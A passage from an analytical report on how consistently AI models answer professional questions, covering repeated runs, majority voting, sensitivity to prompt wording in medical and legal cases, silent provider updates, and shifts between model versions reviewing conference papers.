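The last column gives each model's flip rate, and the most capable models do not have the lowest rates. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. Over five runs on the same document, Claude Opus 5.5 rated this requirement satisfied once, not satisfied once and impossible to determine three times. The satisfied and not satisfied ratings cited different studies from the document.

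The passages quoted as evidence changed more often than the label, so two assessors who read them before deciding might both see "Satisfied" but form different impressions of how strong the case was.

Suzuki tested whether long chains of reasoning cause the variation by giving an early difference more room to grow. When reasoning was turned down to its lowest setting on the eight combinations that allowed it, label changes became more common in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42. Variation also differed between services. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature 0, gave varying full texts on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on only 2 through Amazon's.

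Batching alone can change a decision. When Suzuki sent the 70 prompts to a self-hosted model, Gemma 4 31B, from eight senders at once, the full text varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. With batch-invariant serving, neither varied. This method guarantees consistent output only for a fixed type of chip and fixed software settings, and every step has to use it. When the software that reads scanned pages ran without it, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents, so the model would have received different inputs from the same file.

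Some products return only a choice and its probability, without generated text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to five such decision models. Four made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. They were more repeatable than most of the chat models in Suzuki's test, though the tasks were different.

### When the answer never changes

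Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident, and the court must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which would allow her the full $750,000. The case had eight versions, which varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which judges decide which state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute and use that state's law. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

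GPT-5 ran 25 times on each version at a temperature of 1, which users cannot change. It reached the legally correct outcome in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. After 25 identical answers to one version, the true rate of different answers could still be as high as 11%, but across all 200 runs that upper limit falls to about 1.5%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore need not produce varying decisions, because random draws will keep returning the same answer if it has nearly all the probability.

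Each judge decided once, so the 52% includes differences between judges, whereas running one model 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times. Posner and Saran accept that this makes the comparison with judges less direct. The comparison is still fair for an office where everyone uses the same model, because that model would take the place of many separate judgments.

Posner and Saran also doubt that "correct" is the right word for answers to the South Dakota versions, because they think the standard leaves judges room to choose the law of the accident state. If so, some of the judges' errors were legitimate differences of opinion. GPT-5 still chose the law of the parties' home state every time, so a model can answer consistently even when lawyers could reasonably disagree.

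A question is contested for a model when the model gives the possible answers similar probabilities, and these are only partly the questions people find hard. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model called Jev graded student chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change occurred where the average probability was between 40% and 60%.

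Several things seem to bring the probabilities of competing answers closer together. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's summaries gave both sides equally strong arguments, whereas GPT-5 received full legal briefs and sources in a case where the doctrine points one way. The models also differed by a generation, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the questions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered disputed questions of healthcare ethics ten times each, on five- or seven-point scales. The typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question, which is far more consistent than random answers but well short of GPT-5's unanimity.

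Gaps in the prompt probably affect consistency too. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write code that predicts, for instance, a child's risk of harm if social workers do not step in. Past records include children whom social workers did help, and sound code has to allow for that. When the prompt left the method open, five of the newest models wrote sound code in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the share was 99–100%. These shares pool 30 runs from each of the five models, so the 23% could come from one model that was always right and four that were almost always wrong. It therefore does not measure run-to-run variation. The 99–100% result leaves almost no room for variation between runs or between models.

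### Is the variation random?

*Same Question, Different Answers* argues that human inconsistency follows identifiable patterns, while AI inconsistency is random noise "without discernible triggers". If so, a manager could allow for a colleague's tiredness or severity but could not predict when an AI's answers would vary.

This is right only about single runs. Nobody can predict which of 20 identical requests will return the minority answer, and users cannot see server load even when it is the cause. It is easier to predict which questions are affected. The article's own figures range from near-perfect consistency on multiple choice to under 26% on complex research, and Jev's changes all fell on borderline answers. A manager can therefore find the risky questions in advance by repeating a sample of them.

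Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that some questions are harder for every model, but that stability also depends on the model. In their test, 24 questions were unstable in all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, and 160 were stable in all three, against an expected 126. But they stress how little the models' unstable questions overlap, and the correlations between the models' stability were low, from 0.12 to 0.18. Gemini was also slightly less stable on longer questions, while the other two models showed no such effect. An office therefore cannot assume that a question one model answers consistently will get consistent answers from another.

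The article's example of a human pattern is that judges' decisions correlate with their political views. That is a difference between people, so it isn't comparable to one model's variation from run to run. The proper human comparison is occasion noise, such as the software developers' differing estimates when they judged the same task twice, and much of that has no known trigger either. Differences between models can be as systematic as political ones. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked models whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

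### Taking a majority over several runs

An obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Suppose two colleagues each do this with a yes-or-no question. The chance that they end up with different answers depends on how lopsided the model's probabilities are:

| Probability of the more common answer | One run each | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
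| 80% | 32% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% | 45% |

Voting across repeated runs works well when the model already clearly favors one answer, but it does almost nothing when the answers are nearly tied, even with 15 runs instead of one. Numerical answers can be averaged instead, and averaging *n* runs divides the run-to-run part of σₐ² by *n*.

Majority voting can raise or lower accuracy. If the right answer comes up in 80% of runs, a majority of 15 is right 99.6% of the time, but if it comes up in 45% of runs, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting cannot help if the model always makes the same mistake. In Posner and Saran's additional tests, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's doctrine was. It therefore followed South Dakota's standard 100% of the time and Wyoming's rule 0% of the time, so a majority vote in a Wyoming case would have picked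 the wrong law however many runs it included. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found the same problem when it asked three models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. The models gave nearly identical lists on every run, but some of those lists had no genes in common with the correct one.

Voting also doesn't remove variation caused by factors that are the same for every vote, such as the prompt's wording, the model and the day. Two colleagues who put the contract question to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would disagree slightly more often after voting than before, because voting would remove Claude's occasional recommendations of breach. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, so voting would not have changed any of that day's labels. But for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label was different on the second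 day, although the model's name had not changed.

Asking once and giving everyone the saved reply also stops colleagues from receiving different answers, and it takes less computation than asking repeatedly. Batch-invariant serving at temperature 0 has much the same effect for identical prompts. Both methods make the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. If the model was split 51 to 49 between two answers, everyone gets the result of what was nearly a coin toss. Voting first and then sharing the result reduces that risk, provided the vote count is shared too. In the glucose-meter example, the majority answer is "Cannot determine", and an assessor who also learns that the other two runs gave opposite verdicts has a good reason to open the document.

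## Changing the wording of the question

A model can give two colleagues different advice because they worded the same question differently (prompt sensitivity), even if it always gives the same answer to identical wording. Published estimates of how often rewording a question changes the answer range from under 1% to 59%, largely because researchers made different kinds of changes, tested different models and scored the answers differently.

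### What counts as the same question

Suppose an insurance assessor asks an AI assistant, "Should we pay this claim, yes or no?" A colleague's question about the same file could differ in several ways:

| Change | Example | What a consistent model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "no or yes" in place of "yes or no", a typo, capital letters | Keep its decision |
| Paraphrase | "Ought we to pay out on this claim?" | Keep its decision |
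| Irrelevant fact | "The claimant has a dog." | Keep its decision |
| Altered meaning | "Could we refuse this claim?" | Perhaps answer differently |

An insurer may be entitled to refuse a claim that it ought to pay, so a model can correctly answer yes to both the original question and "Could we refuse this claim?" A researcher who treated the two questions as equivalent would wrongly record a flip.

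Rewordings that accidentally change the correct answer can easily account for most of a measured flip rate. Suppose a model's decision changes on 4% of true paraphrases, but 10% of a study's rewordings change the correct answer, and the model follows every one of those changes. The measured flip rate is then 10% plus 4% of the other 90%, or 13.6%. This error inflates the flip rate more for models that detect changes in meaning more reliably.

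Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, study AI judges, which are models that grade other text, for example by deciding whether a statement is true. In an earlier version of their test, one template mistakenly reversed what the answers meant, which raised the measured disagreement of every model. They withdrew that version. The new one has 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction. A program checks that both wordings ask for the same set of answers, point in the same direction, use the task's vocabulary and are not near-copies. They concede that these checks cannot prove that two instructions ask for the same judgment.

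In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked whether reworded questions kept their crucial information. An AI model reviewed samples of every kind of change, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as deleted or merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the cases judged, meaning that the question could still be answered and the correct answer stayed the same. This criterion works for exam questions, but a disputed settlement has no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether asking if it is "fair" is the same as asking if it is "reasonable".

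*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a stricter standard, treating a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. It tests each prompt only for the effects of typos, line breaks and synonyms. By this standard, colleagues who each write their own prompts are using different instruments.

### Medical advice and the patient's style

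Patients describe the same symptoms in very different styles. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether style affects the advice patients get from AI models. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which the patient's gender mattered medically. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They made nine changes to the messages and recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other clinical resource.

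Because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, the advice sometimes changed even when the message did not. The researchers therefore subtracted the flip rate that they got by asking the original question again. The table gives the remaining flips in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
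| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All uppercase | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Colourful language had the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret. An AI model rewrote those messages, and tone can carry information, since a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom gives weaker evidence of having it. Typos, spaces and lowercase letters carry hardly any medical information but still changed the advice about managing at home by 6 to 7 points, so these rows are better evidence of true prompt sensitivity.

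The flips also tended in one direction, which biases the advice against people who write in certain ways. Across the nine changes, the models switched more often to advising patients to manage at home. This advice rose by about 4 percentage points in cases where clinicians thought the patient needed more care. When the researchers added extra spaces, errors rose about 7% more for female patients than for male patients.

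*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) added facts to the prompt instead of changing its style. The researchers invented 50 patients with 15 clinically relevant features each, such as diagnosis and hours of sleep, and asked four models to score the risk that each patient would need hospital care. They then added up to 50 further details, five at a time, such as eye colour, pet preference and recycling habits. They also framed the request in four ways: neutrally, as a logical exercise, as a matter of human impact, and as a clinical expert's judgment. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

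Under all four framings, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting values as irrelevant details accumulated. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trend under three framings. The researchers report it under two for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only the result for the neutral framing clearly passes their corrected significance threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable trend under most framings, though the logical framing changed how far its scores moved.

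These results are weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. The researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so random variation counts as movement too. They also report that the scores became more variable as details accumulated, which would increase the measured movement even if the true average risk stayed the same. Some of the supposedly irrelevant details may be relevant, since coffee can affect sleep and anxiety. The audit also tracked scores rather than decisions, so it does not give a flip rate.

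As with repeated runs, answers that stay the same across wordings can still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer on 600 medical questions. Each question was given in five wordings: the original, a formal version, a plain one, a bare one, and one that told the model to answer as a practising physician. A model's consistency score is the share of the five wordings that produced its most common answer to a question, averaged over the questions. Gemma 2 scored highest, at 0.85 to 0.89 depending on the exam, but answered only 33% to 44% of the questions correctly. On 77 of the 200 questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings.

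Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.77 to 0.81, but more accurate, at 49% to 65%. Even with a score of 0.8, two wordings picked at random would disagree 40% of the time if every question split four to one. Telling the models to act as a physician lowered accuracy in all of them, by as much as 21.5 percentage points, so a professional who adds this instruction to improve a small model's advice may get worse advice.

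### Legal readings that change with the question

Lawyers disagree about whether models are consistent enough to interpret legal texts. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude that they are not. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which depended on the ordinary meaning of a term such as "accessory". They worded the question nine ways for each dispute. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or offered two options in either order, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

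A model gave the same verdict under all nine forms of the question in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When the researchers asked Llama 70B whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered", the share of disputes in which it found coverage shifted by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers warn that a party to a lawsuit could go "prompt shopping", rewording the question until the model gives the reading that party wants.

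The count of 9 unanimous results in 2,070 exaggerates the problem for a normal user, because a single dissenting answer breaks unanimity, as in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test. The 15 models also include GPT-2, from 2019, and several others that gave nearly the same answer to every dispute. GPT-4 was unanimous on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but on 120 of the others at most two forms dissented. The published counts imply that two forms picked at random gave different GPT-4 verdicts about 31% of the time.

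Part of that 31% probably arises because negative questions in English can be ambiguous or hard to follow. If someone asks "Is John not covered?", the answer "no" can mean either that he is not covered or that he is. The researchers count it as "covered". They acknowledge that "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people. By contrast, "yes or no" and "no or yes" were the two forms least likely to produce the minority verdict. But difficult negatives do not explain everything, because the models were unanimous on only a third of the disputes even after the researchers dropped the four most troublesome forms.

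Grimmelman and colleagues found similar problems in a real case about a prenuptial agreement. The agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. When GPT-3.5's answer began with "the … filing", the model was twice as likely to fill the gap with "first" as with "second". When it began with "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. When the question was multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 nearly always chose option A, whichever date it contained. The order of the options affected GPT-4 models less, but swapping the spouses' names raised how often they avoided a direct answer from about 50% to about 80%.

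Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid one term in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to choose among four accounts of what the parties had agreed. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time and the 48 lawyers 59%. Six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were right 88% of the time over 120 runs, with the options in random order.

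The models also disagreed with one another far less than people did. If 88% of runs choose the right answer, two runs picked at random must agree at least 77% of the time (0.88²). Two members of the public could have agreed less than 60% of the time, even if everyone who was wrong about a contract had picked the same wrong answer.

Purushothama and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by varying the question while keeping the model fixed. Arbel and Hoffman measured the spread of opinion among readers who got nearly the same main question. A model can answer badly when a question is phrased in the negative and still agree with other models when they all get the same plain question. Nobody gave the nine forms of the question to people, so the insurance study cannot show that people would have answered more consistently.

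The studies also differ in their models and methods. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages and took the probabilities of the first word as the answer, so no model could reason before answering. Arbel and Hoffman used the strongest models available at the time. Their contract questions also had a right answer, which was often the conventional one. In a further test on 119 recent contracts, the models were correct about 94% of the time when the hidden term followed the usual market or legal default, and 60% of the time when it departed from it. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and an AI-assisted review classed all five terms as reversals of a default.

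Close agreement between models may mean that they all follow the conventional reading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows this on a small scale. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left a point open, two examiners followed one coherent reading and the third followed another, while 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the majority's range.

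*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection to Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Asking the question assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics have attacked only the second assumption.

Arbel and Hoffman, who do not want models to replace judges, propose that each side in a lawsuit disclose its model and prompt, and that the other side run its own query. This would expose a slanted question. But a party that tried 50 prompts and disclosed the most favorable one would still look honest unless the court also required a record of the other 49.

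### Separating wording from chance

When a reworded question gets a different answer, the wording may be responsible, or the model might have answered differently anyway. Brittlebench divides the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into a part due to differences in question difficulty and a part due to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they could not separate run-to-run variation from the effect of wording. The prompt part includes both, and they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

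Prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in results for most of the downloadable models tested, and just over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wording can account for a large share even when it seldom changes the result, if the model rarely fails for any other reason. For example, a model might always get eight questions out of ten right, and get each of the other two right under half of the wordings. Wording would then account for 56% of the variation in its results, but two wordings picked at random would give different results on only 10% of questions.

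Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful change of each type and averaged the resulting loss in accuracy over six multiple-choice tests. Typos, deleted words and similar damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in ordinary use. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three kinds of word-level damage fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

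To separate the effect of wording from chance, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked each of 25 AI judges every question twice in each of two wordings. They subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the reduction exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance. The largest reduction, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. This suggests that advice given as a score may depend more on wording than a choice between two options does.

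Subtracting the agreement rate across wordings from the rate on identical prompts can make an inconsistent model look steady, a problem that also affects the medical flip rates from Gourabathina and colleagues. A model that gives the same answer 99% of the time on identical prompts and 94% across wordings loses 5 percentage points. One that gives the same answer only 70% of the time on identical prompts and 68% across wordings loses 2 points, so it looks steadier although its advice is much less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about wording when a judge gives the same answer to identical prompts less than 90% of the time.

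Averages can also hide flips in individual verdicts. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of the prompt moved an AI judge's agreement with reference scores by more than 5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points over 3,771 records. Hundreds of verdicts could change in opposite directions and leave the average where it was, so 0.6 points is not an upper limit on run-to-run variation, although the paper treats it as one. With another pair of models, the format effect differed in size and, on hard questions, in direction.

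### Does the scoring method create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Many studies use a rigid rule, such as searching the reply for an exact phrase or comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", the rule may mark a correct answer as wrong.

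Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on one multiple-choice test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another AI model judged whether the replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

Average accuracy can again stay level while individual answers change. The most useful evidence in the paper comes from a smaller check, in which human readers marked replies to 50 questions from each of the six sets under all 12 templates. For 27% of these questions, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48%. Judging by the paper's agreement statistics, any two templates would differ in this way on between 4% and 9% of questions. Hua and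 colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact. The effect is much smaller than rigid scoring implied, but it is not negligible, and these figures leave out cases in which one wrong answer replaced another.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found that reading a model's written reply can be less reliable than taking the option letter with the highest probability. They gave MedGemma, Google's medical model, 4,183 exam questions and then rearranged the answer options. The smaller version changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one example it chose option B, and it chose B again after a different answer had moved there. Using the most probable letter instead of the written reply raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8% and almost eliminated the tendency to favour certain positions.

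Neither method is always better, so researchers need to read a sample of the replies before they trust a flip rate. Whether scoring errors matter in practice depends on how the answer is used. An assessor who reads "the second option" will understand it, so a scoring error of that kind does not affect the advice. But software that sorts claims by searching each reply for the letter B will make the same mistake as the rigid rule, so in an office that uses it, rewording the question can change how a claim is sorted.

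Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed only a few fixed answers, such as yes or no, and still found that rewording the question reduced agreement, so scoring cannot explain all of the drop.

### How sensitive current models are

Newer models appear to cope much better with messy text. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, showed four AI judges 3,822 written answers to questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The judge had to decide whether each answer favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation or a mixture of these, at a level they considered realistic, and counted changed decisions:

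| Model | Released | Flip rate, by type of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 4.3–12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 2.5–6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7–2.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 0.7–1.8% |

Even the mixture, which altered nearly half of the text, changed fewer than 2% of Gemma 4's decisions. Four models are too few to show that age explains the difference between them, since the two oldest are also small. In the models that noise affected most, it changed "neither" to a verdict against one person far more often than the reverse, so messy writing made texts look more biased than they were.

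This is a good estimate for superficial changes to fairly clear questions, but professionals often ask for advice because a case is unclear. Rewording, like chance, probably changes more answers when the model is almost as likely to give one answer as another.

Arbel and Hoffman made the closest measurement for contested cases. They described disputes over 145 recent contracts to three models and asked, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. The other 15% includes run-to-run variation, which Suzuki put at 8% to 10% for several of the latest models on a different task. It may also include disputes in which a model's assessment was that neither side should win outright.

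A reasonable working estimate is therefore that current models' answers change about 2% of the time when a clear question contains typos or informal spelling, and 5% to 15% of the time when two people ask about a contested case from different angles. The second range is much less certain because it is based on one set of contract disputes and a rough allowance for chance.

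## Comparing model versions on the same cases

A change in model version can shift many answers in the same direction for everyone who uses the model. An office may therefore become stricter or more lenient from one week to the next without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a fixed snapshot secures

A replacement is easy to notice because the model's name changes. In a silent change, the provider may have changed the model itself, the hidden instructions, a safety filter, the software that runs the model, or the rules that route each request.

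An office can avoid some silent changes by calling a snapshot instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked nine providers. All nine had dated or numbered model names, but only five documented snapshots that customers can pin, and only two listed which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has moved one alias, available since May 2024, through several models. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the same model as in the published safety tests.

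Even a snapshot does not hold everything constant. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines the contracts and documentation of five providers and one hosting company. Four of the six offered fixed versions, but only Anthropic promised without restrictions that these would stay the same, and its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent these changes.

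*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens with each reply. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 such services, each one model at one provider, and recorded the probabilities for the first token. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared replies from before a given time with replies from after it. They then shuffled the replies between the two groups many times and counted how often a random split produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

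In trials on downloadable models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Over more than four months, models hosted by Fireworks changed at a rate of 2.2 times a year each, those on Microsoft's Azure 1.3 times and those on Chutes 0.8 times. None of OpenAI's changed. Hourly checks of one model would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but fewer than a quarter of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, report the probabilities it uses. The method detects changes but doesn't show whether they affected any decisions.

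A snapshot also only delays a model's replacement. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By June 2026, Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from its standard service. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the fourth, GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral both state a notice period of six months but gave three months' notice. These periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model.

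### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison of versions, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks, one of which was to decide whether a number is prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

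In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model could have scored 100% on this test by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither snapshot could test for primes, and the change was in the default answer.

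Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 composite numbers. With these included, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June snapshot called about 99% of the numbers composite, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the model no longer worked through the steps the prompt asked for.

The March snapshot's revised score of 84% fits the critics' explanation quite well, although it seems to show a real ability that could later be lost. The critics had used harder composites, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. If the March snapshot still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. A model could do nearly as well on them by checking the last digit and otherwise guessing "prime".

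Whether an ability or a habit changed matters little for consistency, since the user gets a different answer either way. Accuracy can improve while answers become unstable. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2% between March and June, but 77.2% of its answers changed. GPT-4 became much less accurate on the same task, yet fewer of its answers changed (67.6%).

### Twenty models review the same papers

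Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference. The models were released between February and November 2026. Each read a paper's main text without the authors' names, filled in the conference's review form and rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counts a 3 or 4 as favoring acceptance.

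All the reviews date from 8 to 15 November 2026, before the conference announced its decisions, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. With older papers, a model could have learned them. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed papers from the previous year's conference, it accepted all 11 that it said it recognised, compared with about 5 expected from its record on similar papers.

The main sample had 24 papers. These are the shares that some of the models placed on the accept side:

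| Reviewer | Released in 2026 | Accept side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | early September | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | late September | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 29% |
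| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 4% |
| Human reviewers | | 31% |

Because 24 papers is a small sample, Guo preregistered a larger test on randomly drawn papers. On 183 of them, the share of papers accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper changed from reject to accept in either comparison, so the flip rates equaled these drops, at 52% and 53%.

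Chance explains little of this. When Guo ran models a second time on the main sample, between 0 and 5 papers crossed the threshold, and the changes for the two Gemini models went in both directions.

Changing the prompt affected decisions more than chance did, but less than changing the model version. Guo removed a sentence that warned against inflated scores, then replaced it with a statement that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, and separately cut the hidden instructions in Anthropic's software to one line. These changes moved the share of papers a model accepted by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The gap was widest when the prompt gave both versions the acceptance rate. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%.

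The 52-point gap between these two versions depends on which papers they judged. It was 68 points on the main sample, 44 on another sample of 57 papers and only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year. A change in severity alters the decision only for papers that fall between the old threshold and the new one, and some sets contain more of these papers than others.

OpenAI's models seem steadier, with accept shares between 0% and 29% in every generation. But GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2, a weak rejection. Each model was also given 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of them a 1 or 2, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 18. A model that gives nearly every paper the same rating will be very consistent, but its ratings are of little use to an editor.

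No one yet knows which version judges papers best. Opus 4.6 was much more lenient than the human reviewers, and Opus 5.5 was much harsher. The conference announces its decisions on 16 December 2026. Guo has registered tests of whether the models' rankings predict those decisions as well as a single human reviewer's score does, and whether earlier and later versions predict them equally well.

### Swapping the critiques between versions

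A reviewer has to find a paper's strengths and faults and then turn them into a rating, and a new version could do either differently. To locate the change, Guo took the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 79 papers and removed every score and every sentence about acceptance. Each version then rated all of these stripped critiques without seeing the papers. The shares on the accept side were:

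| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques written by Opus 4.6 | 28% | about 49% |
| Critiques written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Using the newer critiques instead of the older ones lowers the share by 28 percentage points with one scorer and 42 with the other, an average of 35. Using the newer scorer raises it by an average of 14 points. Opus 5.5 was therefore more generous when both models scored the same critique, although it accepted far fewer papers in its own reviews.

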